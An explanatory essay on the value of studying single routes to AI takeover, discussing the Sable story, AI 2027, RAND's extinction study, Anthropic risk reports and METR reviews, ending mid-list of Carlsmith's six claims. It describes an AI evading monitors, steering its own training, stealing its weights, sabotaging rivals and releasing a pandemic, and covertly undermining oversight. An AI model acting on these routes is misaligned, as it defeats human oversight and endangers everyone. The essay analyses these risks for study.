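# Is it useful to study one route to AI takeover when the actual path to failure is unknown?

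## What does it mean to study one route to AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not humans survive. In *What could an AI-caused existential catastrophe actually look like?*, the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours tells two stories of how this might happen. In one, people may survive but lose all influence over their lives and future, and in the other, everybody dies on the same day.

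People who study the risk of AI takeover often work through one detailed account of how it could happen, while saying that events will almost certainly unfold differently. This looks odd to outsiders, and a few definitions help explain why they do it.

A *route* is a specific sequence of steps that could lead to a takeover or some other catastrophe. For example, an AI might copy itself out of the company that made it, earn money online, and spend the money on influence over a government. The *endpoint* is the outcome of a route, regardless of the steps that led to it. A *scenario* is a written story of one possible future. It includes a route and the surrounding circumstances, such as the year, the company, what the public knows, and what other countries are doing.

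Claims about routes and claims about endpoints differ in their logic. Suppose a friend is coming to dinner from another town. "She will catch the 5.40, change at the junction and walk from the station" is a *conjunctive* claim, one that is true only if every one of its parts is true. A missed connection makes it false, and so does a lift from a neighbour. "She will be here tonight" is *disjunctive*: it is true if at least one of several things is true, namely that she comes by train, or drives, or takes the bus. Her host can be confident of the second claim while expecting the first to be wrong somewhere. (A disjunctive claim isn't automatically a likely one. If she has the flu, no choice of transport will help.)

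The claim that AI will take over by a particular series of nine steps is more specific, and so less likely to be true, than the claim that AI will take over somehow. Anyone who studies a single route is therefore studying events that will probably never happen as described, in the hope of learning about a takeover that might happen.

### The story of Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. The title states the book's thesis, and "it" refers to superintelligence, an AI that outperforms every human at almost every mental task. The first part argues for the thesis in general terms. The second part tells one story, in three chapters, about an AI named Sable. SuperSummary's study guide retells the plot chapter by chapter.

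A company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, a model that reasons in strings of numbers instead of words and performs better the more machines it runs on. To test its abilities, Galvanic runs it overnight on hard mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis, using 200,000 GPUs (AI chips) for 16 hours. Sable uses most of that computing power to gather knowledge and refine how it thinks. After an hour, its reasoning has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring tools no longer detect the thoughts they were built to catch, and Sable works out that it could accomplish more if it escaped. It has no direct internet access, but Galvanic is going to train it further on the night's work, strengthening whatever patterns of thought led to good answers. So Sable repeats certain thoughts while it solves problems, and the engineers unknowingly train those thoughts into every later copy.

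Days later Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the copies begin to coordinate. They steal the eight-terabyte file of numbers that makes up the model and set up an unmonitored copy on 2,000 GPUs. Sable also replaces the design of Galvanic's next public model with its own. Over the following months it gathers money, human helpers and access to biology laboratories, and it sabotages rival AI projects. Then it designs a virus that gives people a mild cold and, about a month later, cancer. A tenth of humanity dies within six months of the outbreak. The survivors turn every available GPU over to a version of Sable that proposes cures, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself. It becomes superintelligent, no longer needs people, and lets the oceans boil as it uses them to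 cool its power plants.

Real events have already differed from the Sable scenario on one point. Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis that first night but held back because a proof would have drawn attention. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and announced the result at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

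Whether two stories follow the same route to AI takeover depends on how finely one describes the steps. One example is a video retelling of the Sable scenario by AI in Context, a channel run by 80,000 Hours. *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists what the video changed. In the video, Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, while in the book it is one mind spread over all the chips. It also adjusts its own weights directly instead of steering Galvanic's next round of training. The changes were meant to simplify the plot and make the AI closer to present models, partly to show that a risky situation doesn't depend on a major new invention. Both versions follow the same route if the step is described as "Sable plants its aims in later copies", but not if it is described as "Sable manipulates Galvanic's training", which happens only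 in the book. Anyone assessing a claim that a route is far-fetched therefore needs to know which description the claim is about.

### Why tell only one story?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer the Sable story as a forecast. On the book's companion website, under *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that any given guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. In their preface to the story, *Resources for Part II*, they explain that each choice a writer makes may seem plausible alone, but after only a few choices the whole path has become very unlikely. They predict only the ending, and their argument that nearly all paths lead there rests on the first part of the book, not on the story.

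They chose this story because it was "plausible and easy to write". They are unsure whether anything like it will happen soon, but they set it in the near future because a later date would have forced them to invent more technology, which would distract readers and add chances to be wrong. The story also ties together the abstract arguments of the first part, and some readers find a danger more real once they have pictured one way it could unfold. They grant that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, since a large set could show how many paths end in disaster and how few end well, but they had neither the time nor the space to write them.

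They also sketch three other openings. In the first, a breakthrough in memory or learning produces far more capable AIs. In the second, AI progress stalls for years until a researcher finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI spreads slowly through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears, until one day the world passes the point at which coordinated AIs could push humanity aside if they tried. This third story would be very different from the one the book tells, because it involves no breakthrough and needs no overnight experiment or single rogue model.

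They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the truth will be. They expect the real future to be full of odd, accidental details that no reader would accept in fiction, much as social media and obesity would have baffled most people in 1925, who had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. When believability and realism conflicted, they at least sometimes chose believability. For example, they slowed the plot down. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as far as it could, and the story could have jumped from its first chapter to its last. They explain under *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they consider this entirely plausible, but expected such a fast story to feel less so.

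Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker who wrote about AI risk on his blog Cold Takes, has another reason for working with a single scenario. Nobody knows when very powerful AI will arrive, what methods will produce it, or how far safety research will have come by then. His post *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* puts the range of risk estimates at about 1% to about 99%. He uses "nearcasting", which means first answering the strategic questions as if such AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's, because that situation is the easiest to imagine, and then asking how the answers change if things go differently. He compares this to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

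The second step matters as much as the first, because a nearcast that nobody varies is just a guess about the near future. Karnofsky gives another reason to start close to the present. If powerful AI comes soon, there will be little time to react, so thinking done in advance is most useful in that case. He acknowledges that this starting point also introduces a distortion, because if the world has barely changed and transformative AI is about a year away, the transition must be very fast, faster than he expects.

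The first half of the 80,000 Hours article, by contrast, does not commit to one route. Benjamin Hilton, its author, begins by arguing that someone in 1945 who tried to predict how the danger from nuclear weapons would play out would almost certainly have got it wrong, but would still have been right to worry. He then lists seven general ways an AI might gain power, including hacking, money, persuasion and new technology, without trying to say which an AI would use. The two stories come only after this list. Hilton has described the article as part of an effort to make the risk feel more concrete.

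But when readers discussed it online, Hilton put more trust in the general half. He said general work often feels less concrete but is more likely to be correct, and can guide actions that help across many scenarios instead of preparing for a single unlikely event. One reader had complained that the second story skips the essential step, going straight from a successful product launch to the death of everyone on Earth. Hilton answered that any guess about the technology behind such a sudden takeover would very probably be false and teach nobody anything. Another participant, who also worried about sudden takeovers, thought a few guesses would still make the danger easier to grasp. Hilton didn't object to all concrete work, and praised nearcasting in the same exchange, but he was wary of basing decisions on one specific chain of events.

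### Five jobs for one route

These writers want different things from a route, and some of their disagreement comes from that. A route can have at least five jobs.

Studying one route can *show that takeover is possible*. If a sceptic says that software without a body could never overpower eight billion people, a single workable route is a counterexample, even if events are unlikely to follow it. *Estimating risk* requires much more. To estimate how probable takeover is, a researcher needs a probability for the route and some idea of how it relates to all the routes nobody has written down.

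A route can also help people *find defences*. Jakub Kraus uses Sable this way in his review of the book for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025). He treats each barrier that Sable gets past as one that people could strengthen. Researchers could become alarmed when a model starts to think in a language their tools can't read, companies could guard their models better against theft, and biology laboratories could tighten security. Kraus finds much of the plot hard to believe, in particular that a terrible plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI, but the defences he lists don't depend on the plot being believable.

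*Testing a plan* starts instead with a proposal, such as a treaty or a monitoring scheme, and follows it through a concrete course of events to see where it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest something close to this when they invite anyone unpersuaded by their Sable story to write an equally detailed one about how events will go. In their experience, the optimistic stories tend to depend on an AI that is unrealistically weak or unrealistically easy to align (to give the aims its makers intend).

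The remaining purpose is to *make the danger imaginable* for readers who have followed an abstract argument without feeling its force. Sable discusses this purpose more openly than any other, and many of the choices made in writing it suit that purpose.

A choice that makes a route useful for one purpose can make it unsuitable for another. The slow pace of the Sable story helps readers follow it, but would mislead anyone who used it to judge how much warning people will get. Galvanic is a fairly careful company because the authors wanted to give Sable a challenge, according to the list of questions on the site for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That makes the story a harder test of whether an AI could get past precautions, but it isn't evidence of how careful real companies will be.

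Scott Alexander, who worked on the rival scenario AI 2027, objects in his Astral Codex Ten review to the invention that lets Sable think better on more machines. He considers it an extra, unjustified assumption that turns a world of many gradually improving AIs into one where a single AI becomes dangerous all at once. If the story is meant to estimate risk, this objection is serious, because the conclusion may depend on a technology that the story gives no reason to expect. The objection matters far less to a security team that wants to know how a model might smuggle out a copy of itself, since that step can be dangerous with or without the invention. Alexander also complains that each new plot twist gives readers another chance to decide the whole story sounds crazy, which affects how well it helps them imagine the danger.

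## What does finding a workable route prove, and what if none is found?

One workable route is enough to refute the claim that AI could never take over, just as one unlocked window is enough to show that a house isn't secure. Finding no workable route is some evidence for the claim but doesn't prove it, because there may be routes nobody has tried, like windows an inspector hasn't checked.

Nobody can test a route to AI takeover by trying it, the way a burglar can test a window by climbing through it. Anyone who presents a workable route is therefore presenting an argument that it would work, and that argument may be flawed. Philosophers of history and biology have thought about arguments of this type for decades.

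### How-possibly explanations

In 1957 the philosopher William Dray gave the name "how-possibly explanation" to an account of how something could have happened, as opposed to why it had to. In one of his examples, listeners to a baseball broadcast hear that a fielder has caught a ball high up against a fence they know is twenty feet tall, and they can't imagine how. The explanation is that he ran up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform. The ladder doesn't explain why he made the catch, since another fielder might have stayed on the ground, but it removes the listeners' reason to think the catch impossible.

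A takeover route can address doubts in the same way, one at a time. Suppose a sceptic thinks AI couldn't take over because software can't do physical work. In the Sable story, Sable recruits people to do that work, and if that part is sound, the sceptic needs a new reason. But recruiting people doesn't resolve Kraus's doubt about the long, unsuspected plague.

A how-possibly explanation shows how something could happen, and it differs from a made-up story because it has to fit some body of information. Patrick Forber, a philosopher of biology, argued in 2010 that things are only possible relative to such information. For example, a biologist might show that natural selection could produce a type of trait in an idealised population, given the general theory of evolution. Forber calls this a global how-possibly explanation. A local one must also fit what biologists know about a particular species,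 such as its ancestry and habitat. Biologists still have to test the local explanations against each other to find out how the trait actually arose.

The claim that an AI could outmanoeuvre humanity without breaking any law of physics is global. A local claim is that a given model could copy itself out of a given company, past its current safeguards, and a security team can test much of that. The Sable story contains both kinds of claim, and the whole route is only as well supported as its least-supported step. A company could use its own systems to stage something close to the theft of the model file. The invention that lets Sable think so much better on more chips breaks no law of physics, but readers have to take it on trust, which was Alexander's complaint.

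### A lower bound on what an AI could do

Yudkowsky draws a bigger conclusion from a single route. His usual example is nanotechnology: an AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, gets people to make the first ones without knowing what they are, and lets the machines spread until it can kill everyone at once. He doesn't predict that this will happen. He calls it a lower bound, meaning the least that a sufficiently powerful mind could do. (The bound is on the AI's abilities. It says nothing about how probable a takeover is.)

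According to the argument, there is a physically possible way to overpower humanity. A mind more capable than ours will do at least as well as any plan we can think of, because it can use our plan if it finds nothing better. So such a mind could overpower humanity.

The middle step depends on the fact that the best option in a set is at least as good as any other. If a route *r* would succeed with probability V(*r*), and an AI can choose among many routes including *r*, then its best route succeeds with probability at least V(*r*).

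This makes the argument hard to refute by attacking its example. Showing that no AI would use nanotechnology doesn't weaken it, since Yudkowsky expects a smarter mind to find something better. A critic would have to show that the route wouldn't work or that the AI couldn't take it, and even that would only remove one example. The argument is also only about ability, so whether an AI would want to do such a thing needs a separate argument.

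Some people now make the same claim without giving an example. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. She expects that AIs produced by a cycle of AI improving AI would quickly develop new weapons and "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Without a route, the claim depends entirely on the premise about more capable minds, and Mother Jones notes that many premises behind such forecasts are still hotly contested.

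The best evidence that a physically possible route exists comes from biology. Soares points out in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that living things already do engineering with molecular precision, so trees and viruses show the least that such engineering can achieve. He thinks high-quality thinking is very likely the scarce resource, because an AI with an internet connection could get money and hire people to do the physical work.

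Critics used to object to this by asking Yudkowsky how he knew that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold. That objection is weaker now that DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has largely done it, in 2020. But AlphaFold 2 learned from decades of laboratory measurements, so its success doesn't show how far an AI could get by thinking alone. Living cells show that molecular machines can exist, but not that a mind could design a working one from first principles that could conquer the world.

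Joe Carlsmith, who studied AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had tried to write such routes. In his replies to Soares, he said that nanotechnology and biotechnology often seemed uniquely frightening, especially when combined with nearly unlimited hacking. Without them, an AI might still win by persuasion, by economic productivity, or by seizing ordinary weapons and infrastructure, but he found those stories harder to make convincing.

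Without the virus, Sable still has money, helpers and a habit of sabotaging its rivals, but the story no longer explains how it goes from being a rich, well-hidden criminal to running the world. So the many published takeover stories may give less support than their number suggests, if most of them need the same few technologies.

Carlsmith added that things nobody can think of right now are also a big source of danger, plausibly the biggest. That may be true, but a route that nobody can describe can't serve as an example of a workable one. Soares answered that unlimited hacking, nanotechnology, biotechnology, the direct hacking of human minds and unknown physics are easily enough to support the argument. This explains his confidence, since he sees no reason to exclude those technologies, but it doesn't supply the missing stories. The two also gave very different estimates of the overall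 risk.

The premise that a more capable mind does at least as well is also true only if the AI has whatever the plan requires, including time, access and information. And more intelligence doesn't always help. In noughts and crosses, even a perfect player can only draw with a competent adult. Intelligence can help far more in the real world, but the argument was supposed to establish, among other things, how much it would help in a contest against eight billion people who are already here.

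People also disagree about how capable an AI must be to take over. Soares thinks dangerous abilities can arrive abruptly, because an AI that is 90% of the way through designing a nanomachine doesn't have a machine with 90% of the effect. Carlsmith wasn't sure. The first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and it took years of improvement before they could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. If takeover technologies improve in the same way, people will see crude versions first and have time to react. Yudkowsky's argument applies to a "sufficiently" powerful mind, so it could be sound without helping anyone decide whether next year's model is powerful enough.

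### Do the defenders stand still?

A route that would work today might no longer work by the time an AI tries it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised this objection to AI 2027, the scenario by Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In one of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 covers the countryside in factories and solar panels, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

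In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin leaves aside whether AI will progress as fast as AI 2027 predicts. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now. Yet the scenario also forecasts cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he thinks people who can develop those can also defend themselves against a disease.

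Buterin roughly estimates that better ventilation and air cleaning might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. If infected people learned of it immediately and stayed at home, that might give another factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system another 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to about one at most, so the outbreak could no longer grow. The factors are guesses, and someone might design a disease more contagious than measles. But Buterin also thinks defenders could achieve far larger reductions, because if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

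Buterin applies the same reasoning to computer security. AI 2027 describes 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI thinking at 2,400 times human speed. If even they can't write code without fatal flaws, he says, people should reconsider how powerful superintelligence is. He admits he is more optimistic about this than most security experts. To defend against an extremely persuasive AI, he wants people to have their own AI that is loyal to them and nearly as clever.

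Buterin acknowledges that his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities independent of the leading AI have to control physical security. The AI mustn't be able to hack all of their defences at once, and it mustn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He is unsure whether the first condition will hold. The defences don't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

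The inequality in Yudkowsky's argument still holds, but V(*r*), the chance that a given route succeeds, falls as the defenders improve. A plan that would succeed in 2025 therefore doesn't give a lower bound on what an AI could do in 2030 if everyone else has had five years of help from other AIs.

The objection is strong against AI 2027, where the attack comes late, in a world that AI has already transformed. It is weaker against Sable, which releases its virus while human society is still much as it is today, and sabotages competing AI projects so that no second-strongest AI can help humanity. Even in AI 2027, Consensus-1 is already building over the planet as it likes by the time it releases its weapons. Better air filters might save lives at that point, but the takeover has already happened, so the condition about local control matters more.

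### Do nearly all paths end in the same place?

Even if one route works, takeover could be either the usual result of building very powerful AI or a rare accident. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it is the usual result. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that when almost all pathways have the same endpoint, the endpoint is predictable even if the path isn't.

People who argue this way often use chess as a comparison. We can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without being able to predict its moves. The Elo rating system predicts average scores using only the difference between the players' ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. That is about 0.91 for a 400-point lead and about 0.99 for an 800-point lead.

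The comparison does answer the objection that a person who can't describe the path shouldn't predict the endpoint. But the chess prediction rests on millions of recorded games between strong and weak players, agreed rules, and the fact that both players are trying to win. There is no record of contests between humanity and a superintelligence, and people disagree about what an AI could physically do and whether humans could switch it off. The comparison also assumes that the AI would be humanity's opponent, but whether it would be is the question of alignment.

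The Sable story can't support the claim about "almost all pathways", because that claim is about a proportion and the story supplies only one pathway, with an ending its authors chose. Even the hundred stories that Yudkowsky and Soares wish they'd had room for would have this problem. A hundred stories by optimists would mostly end well, and the count would reflect the writers' optimism.

A single story can give some idea of how much would have to go differently for the outcome to change. Yudkowsky and Soares say they tried to stress that Sable has many options and that the plot follows one of them arbitrarily. If a reader can see three ways past an obstacle, it matters less that one of them looks doubtful. But all three depend on Sable's abilities and its indifference to people. A reader who thinks that real AIs will be weaker, or will care about people, can accept every alternative and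 still expect a different ending.

### When the search comes up empty

Sceptics have their own reasons to study routes. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, is named after the slang for a person's estimated probability of AI catastrophe. Its two writers spent much of their careers separating real environmental risks from apocalyptic claims. They concluded that people should look carefully at the actual pathways to a catastrophe, because new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones more than anyone admits, and remedies are more readily available. That raises the question of what to conclude if people look carefully and find no pathway that works.

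How reassuring a failed search is depends on how likely it was to find a workable route if one existed. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a route exists. If a search with a 90% chance of finding an existing route finds none, the probability that one exists should drop to about 9%. If the search had only a 20% chance of finding it, the probability should drop only to about 44%. (In general, a starting probability *p* becomes *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*), where *d* is the chance that the search would find an existing route.) When people search for what a much smarter mind could do, they have no good way to estimate *d*, and they are most likely to miss routes that take more than human ingenuity to find.

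The best-known search of this type is a 2025 study by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes the work for readers of Scientific American. The team asked only whether an AI could kill every human, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

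They looked at nuclear war, disease and the climate. They found that an AI that somehow launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries would cause a cataclysm, but probably not extinction. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was harder to dismiss because the team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people. A pathogen that killed 99.99% would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. After the combined pathogens had spread, the AI's main difficulty would be reaching the communities that had cut themselves off.

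The team considered whether an AI could use geoengineering to make Earth uninhabitable. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make much more powerful greenhouse gases, some of which last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. An AI would have to organise their production and hide it from international monitoring.

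The team concluded that the AI would need four things in all of these cases. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective and control the relevant physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help it, while hiding what it was doing for long enough to succeed. Finally, it would have to keep running without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed. Vermeer nonetheless thought it plausible that someone could build an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without meaning to.

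The team ruled out only one of the three routes to extinction it studied, although many took the study as reassurance and the essay's subtitle said that killing off humanity "wouldn't be that easy". It found that the other two would be extremely difficult but couldn't rule them out, and for the greenhouse gases it estimated roughly how much would be enough. Because the team had expected to find no route, the study is better evidence that extinction is possible than a story by someone who already believed it was.

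The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, had two main objections to RAND's work. First, RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate, so the researchers were in effect guessing what a mind far smarter than their own would do. Second, people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the population by the Observatory's calculation. An AI that first gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and however slowly.

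The first objection is correct. RAND chose threats that people commonly see as existential, which is a sensible start but doesn't cover everything. Rotterdam is less convincing evidence of how little force an AI would need. The German army was already in the country, and the Dutch could expect most of their population to survive the surrender. An AI would need something to make its threats as credible and surrender as tolerable. Still, the Observatory is right about the order of events. An AI that already governs people controls the physical systems on RAND's list and has human help, so it has already overcome much of what makes extinction difficult.

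RAND's narrower question is still useful. Anyone can check an estimate of warheads, survivors or tonnes of gas. It is much harder to find anything to calculate when asking whether humanity could lose control, and the Observatory itself complains that this debate depends on whether a person finds a particular scenario plausible. Studying the narrow question also corrects the common assumption that a full nuclear war would kill everyone. And it led the team to recommend fewer warheads, limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics, all of which would be useful even if no AI ever attacked people. But a finding about extinction should not be treated as a finding about takeover, because people could survive a takeover.

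### Risk reports that list pathways

AI companies now draw similar conclusions about their own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, examines eight pathways by which a misaligned model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might do safety research half-heartedly or sabotage particular projects. It might hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or corrupt those models' training data. It might escape and run on its own, or run in secret on the company's computers. It might also interfere with research at another AI company or with decisions in a major government. Sable does versions of several of these when it shapes its successor, gets a copy of itself out and sabotages its rivals.

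Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models was low as of July 2026. But even if each of the eight pathways is unlikely to lead to harm, we can conclude that harm is unlikely only if the eight cover most of the danger. Anthropic claims that they do, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". It spends about two pages on this claim, compared with about nine on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at misbehaving in secret. The support is largely that people at the company thought hard and came up with these pathways. Anthropic had listed the same eight in February, along with an entry for "Other pathways".

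Thinking hard about possible routes has some value, but METR has already found a gap in another part of Anthropic's risk reports. In February, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company hadn't adequately supported this conclusion. The reviewers said the argument missed a route in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can do all of the work.

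METR (2026) published that review in May, and by November researchers were trying to measure the speed-up. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, four people from METR concluded from scores on well-specified tests that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check this properly. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Faster research isn't a catastrophe, but within months people were closely watching the route that had been missing.

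METR also reviewed the section with the eight pathways. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much worse. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

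Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. In the formula above, they suspected that *d* was small, and in that case finding nothing is only weak evidence against a higher risk.

### A barrier that every route must pass

Proving that no route exists doesn't require checking every possible route. In the eighteenth century, people in the Prussian city of Königsberg wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Nobody managed it, but that didn't show that it was impossible. In the 1730s the mathematician Leonhard Euler proved that it was, without trying any walks. A walker who passes through a piece of land arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so she uses bridges in pairs everywhere except where she starts and stops. Such a walk is therefore possible only if at most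 two pieces of land have an odd number of bridges, and Königsberg had four that did.

To prove something similar about takeover, a researcher would have to find a requirement that every route has, including the routes that nobody has thought of, and then show that AI can't meet it. RAND's four requirements look like candidates, but the team got them from three routes, and they don't all extend to others. Sable, for example, never needs extinction as an objective, since the boiling oceans are only a side effect. The requirement that an AI be able to carry on without people holds up better for extinction, since an AI that needs human technicians can't afford to lose them all. But it is no barrier to a takeover in which the technicians stay alive and do as the AI wants. (A requirement that many routes share can still be a good place to put a defence.)

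Anthropic's closest thing to a barrier is its claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. If the claim is true, it counts against all eight pathways and many that the company didn't list. Anthropic also argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to make many attempts, and that monitors would notice at least one. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of setting off an alarm. A model that needs 20 attempts then has only about a 1% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 80% if it needs just one.

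The company drew a similar distinction a year earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from its models that summer to be very low, though not fully negligible. The evidence strongly reassured Anthropic about pathways that require a model to perform reliably and evade detection over a long period, but reassured it less about harm from a one-off action, so even a good barrier may not block the shortest routes.

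The calculation with the 20 attempts also assumes that the alarms are independent, but a model that could tell when nobody was watching would wait until then to act. Anthropic lists this sort of problem among the limitations of its report, saying that the models may be better at acting covertly than the company believes and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get bigger.

Even Euler's proof applied only to the bridges that Königsberg had at the time. Bombing in the Second World War destroyed two of them, and a walk can cross each of the remaining five exactly once. Similarly, METR's main reason for accepting that Anthropic's models posed little risk was that they weren't capable enough, and somebody has to check that again for every new model.

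## How does the chance of one route relate to the total risk?

AI takeover by any route is at least as likely as takeover by one workable route. How much more likely depends on how many other routes there are and what they have in common. People who agree on the mathematics still reach very different estimates. Working from the same three claims, Carlsmith arrived at about 5% and Soares at 77%.

### From one route to the total

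The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps, where each is judged on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI tries to escape from the company that made it. If it tries, it has a 50% chance of getting out, and if it gets out, it has a 30% chance of taking over before anyone stops it. The route then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 3%. For any steps A, B and C,

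P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

This rule holds whether or not the steps influence each other, because each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. It's easy to forget this when estimating the probabilities. An AI that has broken out of a well-guarded company is probably unusually capable, so its chance of managing the next step should be higher than that of an AI picked at random.

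The total risk is the probability that at least one route succeeds. It can't be smaller than the probability of any single route, so 3% is a lower bound on it. But the 3% is based on guesses, and if the chance that the AI tries to escape is really 2%, the bound drops to 0.3%.

Now suppose there are five routes, each with a 3% chance of succeeding. The total depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the five routes | Total risk | Total risk after someone closes one route |
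|---|---|---|
| Full overlap (if one would succeed, all would) | 3% | 3% |
| Independence (the success of one has no bearing on the others) | 14.1% | 11.5% |
| Mutual exclusion (at most one can succeed) | 15% | 12% |

Suppose each of five routes has a 3% chance of leading to takeover. If the routes overlap fully, the total risk is also 3%, because four of them add nothing. If they are independent, the chance that none leads to takeover is 0.97⁵, or about 85.9%, so the total risk is about 14.1%. If they are mutually exclusive, the probabilities add up to 15%, the highest total possible under any relation between the routes.

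The last column of the table shows why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against drawing conclusions about overall risk from one blocked pathway. Blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that pathway, but a researcher also has to examine the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

If each route were a complete history of the future, the routes would be mutually exclusive, since only one history can happen. But there would be far too many histories to add up the chance of each. So people describe routes loosely, as takeover "by hacking" or "by persuasion". These routes overlap because an AI can do both.

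Routes can also be linked by a common cause. Suppose all five routes can succeed only if alignment is hard, and there is a 20% chance that it is. If it is hard, each route has a 15% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the total risk is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.85⁵), or about 11.1%.

Suppose instead that alignment has only a 5% chance of being hard, but that each route has a 60% chance if it is. Each route again has a 3% chance, but the total is only about 4.9%. Inventing more routes of this type could never raise it above 5%. On the other hand, anyone who learned that alignment was hard would have to raise their estimate from 4.9% to 99%. (Engineers draw such structures as fault trees.)

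The total risk also depends on which kinds of catastrophe it includes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay contest about AI risk, assumes that people develop AGI (roughly, AI with human-level general abilities) by 2070. It puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about 6% from loss of control over AGI and about 12% from all AGI-related causes. On those numbers, an estimate that covers only loss of control would leave out about half of the total risk.

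### Carlsmith's six claims

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, tried to estimate the chance that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered AIs that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. They also make plans and understand what power would let them do. He then assigned a probability to each of six claims, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

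1. It will become possible and affordable to build such AIs (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed AIs will seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage, or about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina (65%).
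5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

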